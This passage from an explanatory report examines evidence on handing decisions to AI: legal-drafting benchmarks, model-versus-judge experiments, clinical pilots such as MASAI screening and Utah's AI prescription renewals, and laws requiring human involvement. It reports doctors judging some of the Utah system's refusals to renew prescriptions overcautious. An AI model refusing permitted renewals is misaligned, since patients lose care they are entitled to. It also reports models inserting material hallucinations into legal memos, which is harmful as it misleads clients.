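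One task concerns the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. A partner's instructions, about 50 words long, call for a memo on the company's change-of-control clauses, which give the other party to a contract certain rights if the company changes hands. The AI system gets a folder with eight important contracts and other documents that may or may not matter. Harvey has planted nine legal issues in the folder, and the rubric has 57 criteria covering the facts, the severity of each issue, the money at stake and the recommended action. The system completes the task only if its memo meets all 57.

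The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which an answer meets every criterion. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports this rate for 44 models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. As of 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, 27.08%, although it met 96.30% of the criteria.

Multiplication explains much of the difference. If a model has a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, and failing one has no effect on the others, its chance of meeting all 60 is 0.963^60, or about 10%. The same sum for three other models gives:

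| Model | Criteria met | Tasks completed | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 10% |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% | 9% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% | 7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | 4% |

All four models complete more tasks than they would if they missed criteria independently, so the misses must cluster in some tasks. Argon misses about 2.2 criteria per task on average, but about three in the tasks it fails. Some of the clustering may arise because tasks have different numbers of criteria. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 90, Argon would complete 18% of them even if it missed criteria independently.

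The clustering of failures helps a firm only if it can predict which tasks will go wrong. The area of law may help predict this. Vals AI finds that models complete 30.5% of energy and natural resources tasks on average, compared with about 12% of all tasks. But the 120 tasks are spread over 24 areas, and about five tasks per area is too few for a reliable comparison.

A rubric can also miss errors, because it lists what the work should contain and nobody can list every false statement that a model might add. A memo could cover all 57 points about the software company and then warn of a consent requirement that appears in none of the contracts. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore also checks each piece of work against the task's source documents. A single material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the score for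 the task to zero. Artificial Analysis added the check after Harvey found, in studies with legal professionals, that hallucinations were a main factor in which work the professionals preferred.

| Model and setting | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (high) | 13.3% | 92.5% | 0.03 |
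| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |

Muse Spark 1.3 meets more criteria than the other four systems but ranks last because it makes far more false statements. Astra for Law, OpenAI's model for legal work, makes few false statements but meets fewer criteria. It averages 0.03 material hallucinations a task, which can explain only about three failures in 100 tasks, yet it fails 79. Nearly all of those failures must come from unmet criteria, so a lawyer who checked its memos only for false statements would miss most of what was wrong with them.

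These scores are not evidence of a trend. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks. Version 1.1 has revised tasks, new judges and the hallucination check, so Artificial Analysis warns against comparing its scores with the earlier ones. The rankings also depend on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra is only twelfth in the table from Vals AI, which uses different judges and software and has no separate hallucination check.

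### Whether all-pass grading is too strict

Grupen and colleagues defend the all-pass rule by arguing that a report identifying eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful", because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal or surface after it closes. Practising lawyers could reasonably object that nobody treats a first draft this way, since a partner who finds two gaps in an associate's memo sends it back or fills them in. Some criteria also concern formatting, so a formatting error fails a task just as a missed legal issue does. Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, another leaderboard for the same benchmark, notes that the score reflects how often a system gets everything right, "not how close it came".

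Which figure to use depends on how much of the work is delegated. If a lawyer will rework the memo with the contracts open, the share of criteria met is a fair guide to how much the draft will help. If the memo will go to the client after a quick read, the all-pass rate is more relevant. Artificial Analysis also publishes a near-pass rate, which includes work that misses one or two criteria but excludes any work with a material hallucination.

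The objection is hard to settle because there appear to be no published human scores under the all-pass rule. Lawyers might not do very well. If failures were independent, a lawyer who met 99% of the criteria would complete 55% of the tasks, and one who met 98% would complete 30%, barely more than Argon. Norton (2025), an American bankruptcy judge, cites an older study by the contract-review company LawGeex in which lawyers were 85% accurate and the software 94%. That task was different and simpler, but the result is a reason not to assume that a human would score near 100%.

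All-pass scores are also very sensitive to faults in the test and errors in grading. The latest revision removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met. If each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks (14%) had been impossible to pass. If a judge wrongly fails one criterion in 200, a perfect memo with 60 criteria has only a 74% chance of passing.

Language models do the grading in these tests, because paying lawyers to check thousands of criteria would be slow and expensive. *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, gives some reason for caution about this. It compared a model's pass or fail marks with those of human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.60 for 30 answers written by people but only 0.40 for 15 written by language models, which are the kind these tests grade.

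Several models can also agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three models and three people graded how comprehensive answers were. The models agreed with each other much more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the humans' shared view (between 0.16 and 0.33). The models and the people still ranked the three setups being tested in the same order, so a model judge may be more trustworthy for ranking systems than for deciding how good one is.

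Agreement between models may even hide legitimate disagreement between experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. One examiner scored some answers quite differently from the other two, and none of the models scored them the way that examiner did. All three studies used essays or graded scales, and Harvey's yes-or-no criteria may be easier for a model to judge. Even so, a firm that plans to rely on a model's score should have its own lawyers mark a few of the same answers.

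Harvey's commercial interest is another reason for a firm to check the benchmark's criteria against its own standards. LawSites, a legal technology news site, points out that Harvey sells legal AI and decided, with its research partners, what counts as good legal work. The site does not think this makes the benchmark unreliable, and firms can check the criteria themselves because the tasks and rubrics are published.

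### Models compared with judges

GDPval and Harvey's benchmark measure the quality of a finished document. Two experiments by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran instead compare how models and judges decide a case.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes trial, repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. In the four versions of the case, the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same point) or went against it.

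GPT-4o's decisions, like those of law students, depended heavily on precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant. The judges had been influenced by sympathy rather than precedent. However, with 31 judges and four versions of the case, only about eight judges would have seen each version, so the result for judges is much less certain than the result for the model.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary written by Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, describes how they then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it explicitly to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. So telling a model to consider something may not change how it weighs a case, although GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may respond differently.

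Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compares GPT-5 with 61 federal judges, as Lawtee describes in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* In the case they used, a passenger was hurt in a road accident while getting a lift from a friend, and the question was which jurisdiction's law should apply. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, which leaves more to judgement.

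In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-5 followed the law every time. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said the judges were inconsistent and occasionally made factual or legal errors. But Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, and they accept that a judge who departs from a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows.

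Whether the model's consistency is a strength depends on what judges are for. Posner treats it as a possible weakness, because if experience makes people better judges, a model that decides like a law student lacks something judges learn. He suggests that models learn the "official story" of the law, since published opinions give formal reasons and leave out much of what influenced the judge. A litigant could reply that an opponent's likeability should not affect the result, and that experience may have taught judges bad habits as well as good ones. The experiments cannot settle this because they measure only whether a decision followed the law, not whether it was just.

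The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner would rather have a person than an AI system decide a case that could go either way, because people can then dispute the result. His objection to using AI in such cases is not about accuracy.

The results still help someone deciding what to delegate. In the invented case of the 600 leases, a similar model would probably give the textbook reading of the odd clause consistently. That is a useful start, but the firm's property lawyer would have to consider whether a court might depart from that reading when the result is harsh on a small shopkeeper.

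### What these tests leave out

In all of these tests, somebody has already gathered the facts. GDPval's requests usually give the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, removing details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Harvey's tasks are harder in this respect because the system has to decide which files matter, but the folder contains everything it needs. In practice, a lawyer may have to notice that a document is missing, for example when the folder contains an amendment to a lease but not the lease itself.

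GDPval also leaves out conversations with clients. It excludes tasks that require communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge or access to personal data, and it gives the system one attempt with no chance to ask questions. A real client may ask for a report on lease break dates when they are actually worried about whether the largest tenant will survive the year. An expert would have to talk to the client to find that out, and it can change the right answer.

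The graders also judge a memo without seeing how the deal turns out, and neither they nor the system has to compensate the client if it goes wrong. A high score is evidence that a system can produce good work from a complete file, so a firm that wants to know how it handles an incomplete one has to test that itself. The firm could give the system the documents from a closed matter as they first arrived and see whether it asks for the missing ones.

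## What happened when clinical decisions were handed over

Health services, companies and one US state have let AI systems take part in decisions about real patients, so medicine can provide some of the evidence that benchmarks lack about how such decisions affect people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI systems flag findings in images and researchers have run randomised trials. The evidence of benefit is weaker for broader clinical decisions.

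### Deciding how many radiologists read a mammogram

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The MASAI trial in Sweden let an AI system decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists spot possible cancers, but it did not make the diagnosis.

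Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the main results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection figures below come from an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

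| Measure | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not lead to over 20% more interval cancers than screening without it. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the system passed, but not by a wide margin. ecancer, a cancer news site, reports the 12% as a reduction in later diagnoses, but the difference, about 82 women with AI-supported screening against 93 without, could easily be due to chance.

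The higher sensitivity is better evidence of an improvement, but it also needs careful interpretation. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

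The main safeguard was that a radiologist still read every mammogram. The average number of readings per woman fell from two to about 1.12 (2 × 0.56), so roughly one woman in eight got a second reader. Mammograms with low scores were not safe enough to leave unread. In the study of the software's versions, about 13% of the cancers found by screening had scored below 10 on the version used in MASAI, compared with 6.5% on a newer version. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader, and a programme that installs one is no longer using exactly the system the trial tested.

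### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the system to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose. The 192 eligible drugs include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances.

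A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests. It approves the renewal if the answers fit the clinical guidelines and otherwise refers the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that an AI system approved a renewal and can query it.

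The agreement delegates more to the system in each of three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so the system only recommends. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal after it goes out. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic's founders described a stricter first phase to Fortune (2026), with 250 reviews for each category of medication.

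If doctors review 250 patients in total, that is little more than one for each of the 192 drugs, and even if they find no dangerous renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. If they review 250 for each of the nine drug classes, the total is 2,250. Sampling in the last phase can also easily miss rare errors. If the system handles 1,000 renewals in a month and two are dangerous, a 10% sample has only about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of them.

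Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. Per 100 requests, they work out roughly like this:

| What the system did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | The first doctor agreed | 65 to 66 |
| | The first wanted more information, but the second agreed | 4 |
| | Neither agreed | 2 |
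| Did not recommend renewal (28) | Agreed | 19 |
| | Thought it overcautious | 9 |

According to the state's published summary, the first doctor agreed with the system's recommendations in 91% of cases, and at least one of two doctors agreed in 97%. But the second doctor reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent review. These physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the system did not uncover it, the doctors could approve the renewal and it would count as a success.

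Such omissions are the main worry in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a full health record may also show blood tests, a pregnancy, a new diagnosis, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug that still looks active in the dispensing data. The Office points out that ordinary care often falls short of this standard too. Doctors approve renewals from a queue without much review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. The Office also concedes that a patient's recent history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot is meant for.

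The Office decided not to require access to health records. Instead, Doctronic would have to recommend access or a free video appointment, and record why a patient declined both. One reason the Office gave was that the drug list already excluded those for which a full record would matter most. Parts of the same memorandum weaken that argument. The list includes metformin and statins, yet the Office says kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins would be useful and are missing from Surescripts. It also proposes to remove flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, from the list and to require recent blood tests before the system renews certain blood thinners. State-licensed experts had reviewed the list before the launch. These risks came up again when members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised it.

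The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a fair defence of the first phase, but it barely addresses the later ones.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from the system's disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found weaknesses, but the Office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. In this phase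 the system recommends and a doctor decides, so the results so far can't show how safe it would be to let the system decide alone.

### Diagnosing patients and advising on treatment

Renewal starts from a decision a clinician has already made. Diagnosis is much more open, because nobody can list the possible answers in advance or be sure which facts will matter.

Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits that compared its system with the clinicians. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. Fortune reports the company's claim that the system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, but that figure measures agreement on urgent-care treatment plans, not accuracy in renewing long-term prescriptions.

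The system and the clinician disagreed about the most likely diagnosis in about 95 of the 500 visits, but about treatment in only about four. Many minor illnesses need the same treatment, such as rest and painkillers, which could explain the gap, but so could a loose definition of agreement. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses preferred the system's in 36.1% of cases. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The comparison does not show what would have happened to patients if the system had been in charge.

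A larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), tested an AI system with much less authority in 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. It compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. The tool checked clinicians' notes and decisions for errors and alerted them when it found a problem, but they could ignore the alerts. Independent doctors who rated the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

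Clinicians in Nairobi examined the patients, made the diagnoses and chose the treatments, and the system checked their work. The study is good evidence for using AI in this way, but fewer errors in the notes do not prove that more patients recovered. It is a separate question whether doctors improve on AI advice or lose skill by relying on it.

### Giving advice directly to patients

When an AI system advises a patient at home, there is often no clinician to examine the patient or catch a mistake. The patient has to decide what to mention, understand the reply and choose what to do.

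*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 members of the public. Each participant read about a fictional medical problem, then tried to name a condition that might explain it and to choose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use.

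| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% on average |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group. The models evidently had the medical knowledge, but much of it went unused in the conversations. Participants often left out important details, and some did not take up a model's correct suggestion. A test that gives a model the whole case leaves out this exchange of information between person and model, where many of the conversations failed.

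Even without a person involved, the models were also much worse at choosing the level of care than at naming conditions. The level of care matters most in triage, because people can get to hospital in time without knowing what is wrong. Better conversations between people and the models would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out symptoms rather than having them, which could have made them worse at describing them or less careful about the answer. A company that wants to offer such advice now should test its own system with ordinary people, because simulated patients who volunteer every relevant fact would hide the failure that Bean and colleagues found.

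### Speaking for a patient who cannot

Some medical decisions depend almost entirely on what the patient wants. In advance care planning, people record their wishes about treatment in case they later become too ill to express them. One common question is whether doctors should attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the person's heart stops.

Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, built an AI agent on GPT-4o that people could train to answer for them. Fifteen volunteers aged 40 or over told it their preferences and worked through five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagree. The agent's choice matched its user's in 86.7% of the decisions, which would be 65 out of 75.

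Human proxies, usually relatives, misjudge what patients want in about a third of cases, according to earlier research that Sim and colleagues cite. This doesn't show that the agent is better, because it answered questions about imaginary situations for people who had just told it their preferences and were there to confirm or correct it. A relative may have to recall a conversation from years ago in a hospital corridor. Some of the agent's answers may also have been easy to get right. If nearly everybody wants CPR after a treatable infection, an agent that knew nothing about the user would probably predict that choice.

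People's wishes change, and they rarely update their written plans. Once a patient can no longer speak, nobody can check whether the agent's answer is still what they would want. The 86.7% agreement was measured while patients could still speak for themselves and so did not need the agent.

Some participants wanted an agent to help them work out and express their wishes, or to let them practise difficult choices. Others wanted it to defend their wishes in a family argument, or to act as a proxy whose decisions a person would have to approve. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that learns a person's values over time and speaks up for them in conversations about care. These roles leave the choice with people while giving them a better record of what the patient valued. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to act for them, so without an agent, a stranger might decide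 for them.

### What the safer cases had in common

The questions for sorting decisions, from how structured a decision is to what the system has already shown, separate these cases quite clearly.

| Question | Second mammogram reader | Prescription renewal | Advice to clinicians | Advice to patients | CPR proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How structured is it? | Highly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Barely |
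| Who can check it? | A radiologist, who reads every image | A doctor, if the record is complete | The clinician with the patient | Often nobody | The patient, until they lose capacity |
| What could an error cost? | A missed cancer | A serious bleed, for some drugs | Wrong treatment | An emergency left at home | Unwanted CPR, or death |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Partly, at the next screening | Often, if someone notices | Often, if someone notices | Only if the patient seeks help in time | No |
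| Do outcomes feed back? | Yes, within about two years | Hardly, so far | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Does it turn on values? | Very little | Sometimes | Often | Partly | Almost entirely |
| What has the system shown? | Results close to or better than two readers | Agreement with the company's doctors | Fewer errors in one group of clinics | No gain over the control group | Agreement with 15 volunteers |

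Although a missed cancer can kill, the mammogram case was safe because the software had a narrow choice to make, and its worst mistake was to send a mammogram to one skilled reader instead of two. The trial also counted the cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed, and compared the number with a control group's. Utah also gives its software a narrow choice and, for now, keeps a skilled reviewer, but its published results include neither a control group nor a count of what the reviewers missed.

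There are only five cases, and they differ in many other ways, so they don't prove that these features cause safety. The MASAI software reads images and is not a language model, so its success is no evidence that a chatbot would be safe, even in an equally narrow role. The Nairobi and MASAI results still both support keeping a clinician on every case and using the machine as a second reader, or to decide when a second reader is needed.

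### The harm done by not delegating

So far the comparison has been with a doctor who has time to do the work, but many places have no such doctor. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, notes that screening programmes are short of radiologists while new guidelines extend screening to more age groups.

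Suppose a screening programme has enough radiologists for 100,000 readings a year. With two readers for every woman, it can screen 50,000 women and, at MASAI's rates, find about 250 cancers. At 1.12 readings per woman, it can screen about 89,000 and find about 570. Requiring two readers would therefore leave about 39,000 women unscreened. This calculation assumes that only a shortage of radiologists limits the programme, and some of the extra cancers might have been harmless, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even after substantial corrections.

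Utah's case rests on access too. The Office cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and Doctronic says in its proposal that all but five counties are at least partly short of primary care doctors. The health law professor Michelle Mello argues in a JAMA Health Forum article that these barriers are a reason to take the pilot seriously (summarised in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute). Patients who run out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment are also at risk, and a record of AI errors would not include that risk.

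The size of that benefit is easy to exaggerate. The Office and the company both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. That figure includes people who forget, can't afford the drug or dislike its side effects, and faster renewals help few of them. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction" in getting a prescription, which he says includes cost. The Office says it has no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

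The benefit also depends on who uses the service. A patient whose own doctor would have checked her kidneys may be worse off with a quick renewal, while one who would otherwise have stopped her tablets may be much better off. An average over both could hide harm to the first group or benefit to the second. Utah could find out by asking each patient, before the renewal, whether they have a doctor and what they would have done without the service. It could then check how many in each group are still taking the drug six months later and how many have been hospitalized.

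## Decisions that rules reserve to a qualified person

Doctronic needed an agreement with the state of Utah before its system could renew a prescription. Few firms have an agreement like that, so once a firm has sorted its decisions it must check that the law allows the degree of delegation it has chosen. It can ask three questions about each decision:

1. Does a rule forbid an AI system to make it?
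2. If not, does a rule require a person to take part, and what must that person do?
3. Who answers for the result?

The exact wording of a rule matters, because it may ban AI systems from refusing a request but not from granting one, and a duty to involve a person may require much less than it seems to.

### Where an AI system may not decide

Health insurers in California often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Under a state law, SB 1120, their software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. The rule took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), leaves the decision to a licensed clinician who is competent in the clinical issues and who must consider the treating doctor's recommendation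 and the patient's history and circumstances.

The ban does not mention approvals, so an insurer might let software approve simple requests and pass the rest to a clinician. However, the law also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, and a court could decide that this includes approvals. Insurers also need to take care in how they pass requests on, since software that puts doubtful cases in a slow queue may be delaying treatment. When an insurer refuses a request, its letter to the treating doctor must give the name and telephone number of the professional responsible.

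The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a broader rule with more exceptions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this right as a general prohibition, which a company can break even if nobody complains. A company may still automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

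The same case shows that putting a person at the end of the process may not be enough. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and its customers made the decisions. But the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union concluded that a score with so much influence is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the agency would not count as having made a decision and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

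The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it may not cover a recommendation inside a single firm. Still, if staff follow a system's recommendations almost every time, a court may treat the recommendation as the decision, even if the firm says the system only recommends. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that staff have stopped thinking, since a careful reviewer would also agree most of the time with a system that is usually right. The firm needs other evidence that staff are exercising judgement, such as a record of what the reviewer read.

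A European Commission proposal would loosen Article 22 by moving away from the general ban and making automated decisions easier. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects to the proposal. A firm that plans to rely on it should first check whether it has become law.

### Where a person must take part

California's newest law on workplace software requires less of the person involved. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the decision, tell the employee that it did so and, on request, describe the employee's data that the system used. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or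 finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

In June, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analysed an earlier version of the law that would have required an independent investigation. The final law lets the reviewer use the same data that the system used. Suppose software marks a warehouse worker as slow because her scanner was broken for two days. A manager who checks the scanner data will find two slow days and may confirm her dismissal in good faith. To find the mistake, the manager would have to ask the worker or check the repair log, which the law permits but does not require.

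Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will regulate the design of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. These duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

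Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human approval of each decision only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. For other high-risk systems, a provider could comply with Article 14 even if the system decides most cases without anyone reviewing them, though the GDPR might still forbid that arrangement.

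### Where a person only has to answer

Many professional rules allow more delegation than this because they specify who is responsible but leave open who or what does the work. In England and Wales, only authorised people such as solicitors may conduct litigation. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled in the *Mazur* case that they may delegate the tasks involved to unauthorised staff. The solicitor must put proper supervision arrangements in place, according to the summary from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026). According to the passage quoted in Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026), the question is whether the unauthorised person is "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". An unauthorised person who is really running the case commits an offence.

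*Mazur* is about people, and a court might reason differently about software. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has since applied a similar principle to both. Legal Futures reports that the SRA's revised supervision guidance lets firms use AI tools to help supervise, as long as an authorised individual remains accountable for the process and the work.

The SRA had already gone further by authorising Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses to recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access To Justice* (2025) puts the limit at £10,000 per debt and the cheapest service at £2. Approval took eight months, according to the Law Gazette, and came with conditions:

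- The system may not propose case law, where fabrications are a particular danger.
- It takes a step only after the client has approved it.
- The firm checks the quality of the work, and supervised claims more closely at launch.
- Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

These conditions suit the work because small debt claims follow a set procedure and involve limited sums, which limits the loss from even a bad error. But the client's approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A builder who is owed £3,000 can tell whether a letter gives the right invoice number, but probably not whether it makes the right legal claim, so the client depends on the firm to check that.

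The rules described so far would treat some everyday arrangements like this:

| Rule | Likely to be allowed | Likely to break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Software summarises the file, and a doctor reads the history and refuses the treatment | Software refuses, and a doctor looks only at appeals |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A loan officer weighs a score against the applicant's payslips | A lender with no exception to rely on rejects everyone below a score |
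| California SB 947 (from July 2027) | Software flags a worker, and a manager confirms the problem from her work | The flag triggers a dismissal letter |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | A recruiter can understand and overrule a ranking of applicants | The provider sells a ranking that nobody can overrule |
| English solicitors' rules | AI drafts a claim under a solicitor's supervision | The firm treats the software as responsible for the claim |

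### What makes a human decision real

A person who takes part in a decision is really deciding only if they have the authority to overrule the system, enough information to know when they should, and enough time to use that information.

Authority to disagree with the software requires more than permission. A reviewer whose manager queries every disagreement, but never an agreement, will soon learn to agree. SB 947 gives the reviewer some legal power, because an employer may not use an output that the reviewer has found misleading, but it does not prevent the employer from choosing a reviewer who is unlikely to find anything misleading.

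The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the system. SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Similarly, one condition for exempting decision-support software from US medical device regulation is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

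Time is the easiest of these to measure. If an insurer gives a doctor 300 proposed refusals in an eight-hour day, the doctor has 96 seconds for each, which is too little to consider a long medical record. Legal Futures mentions a comparable example from the SRA's guidance, in which a solicitor with their own caseload supervised ten paralegals and reviewed their work every few months. The SRA would not regard that as effective supervision.

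The SRA's *Effective supervision* asks supervisors to consider whether they have the expertise to understand the work and can control it in practice. Putting arrangements in place is not enough. Where work is low-risk and standardised enough to justify checking only a small sample, the sample should include work that the supervised person did not ask anyone to look at. If a firm uses an AI system that flags its own doubtful answers, it can likewise check some unflagged answers too. The SRA expects solicitors to record why they chose their supervision arrangements, and a firm can show this record if a client later complains.

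### What a signature is for

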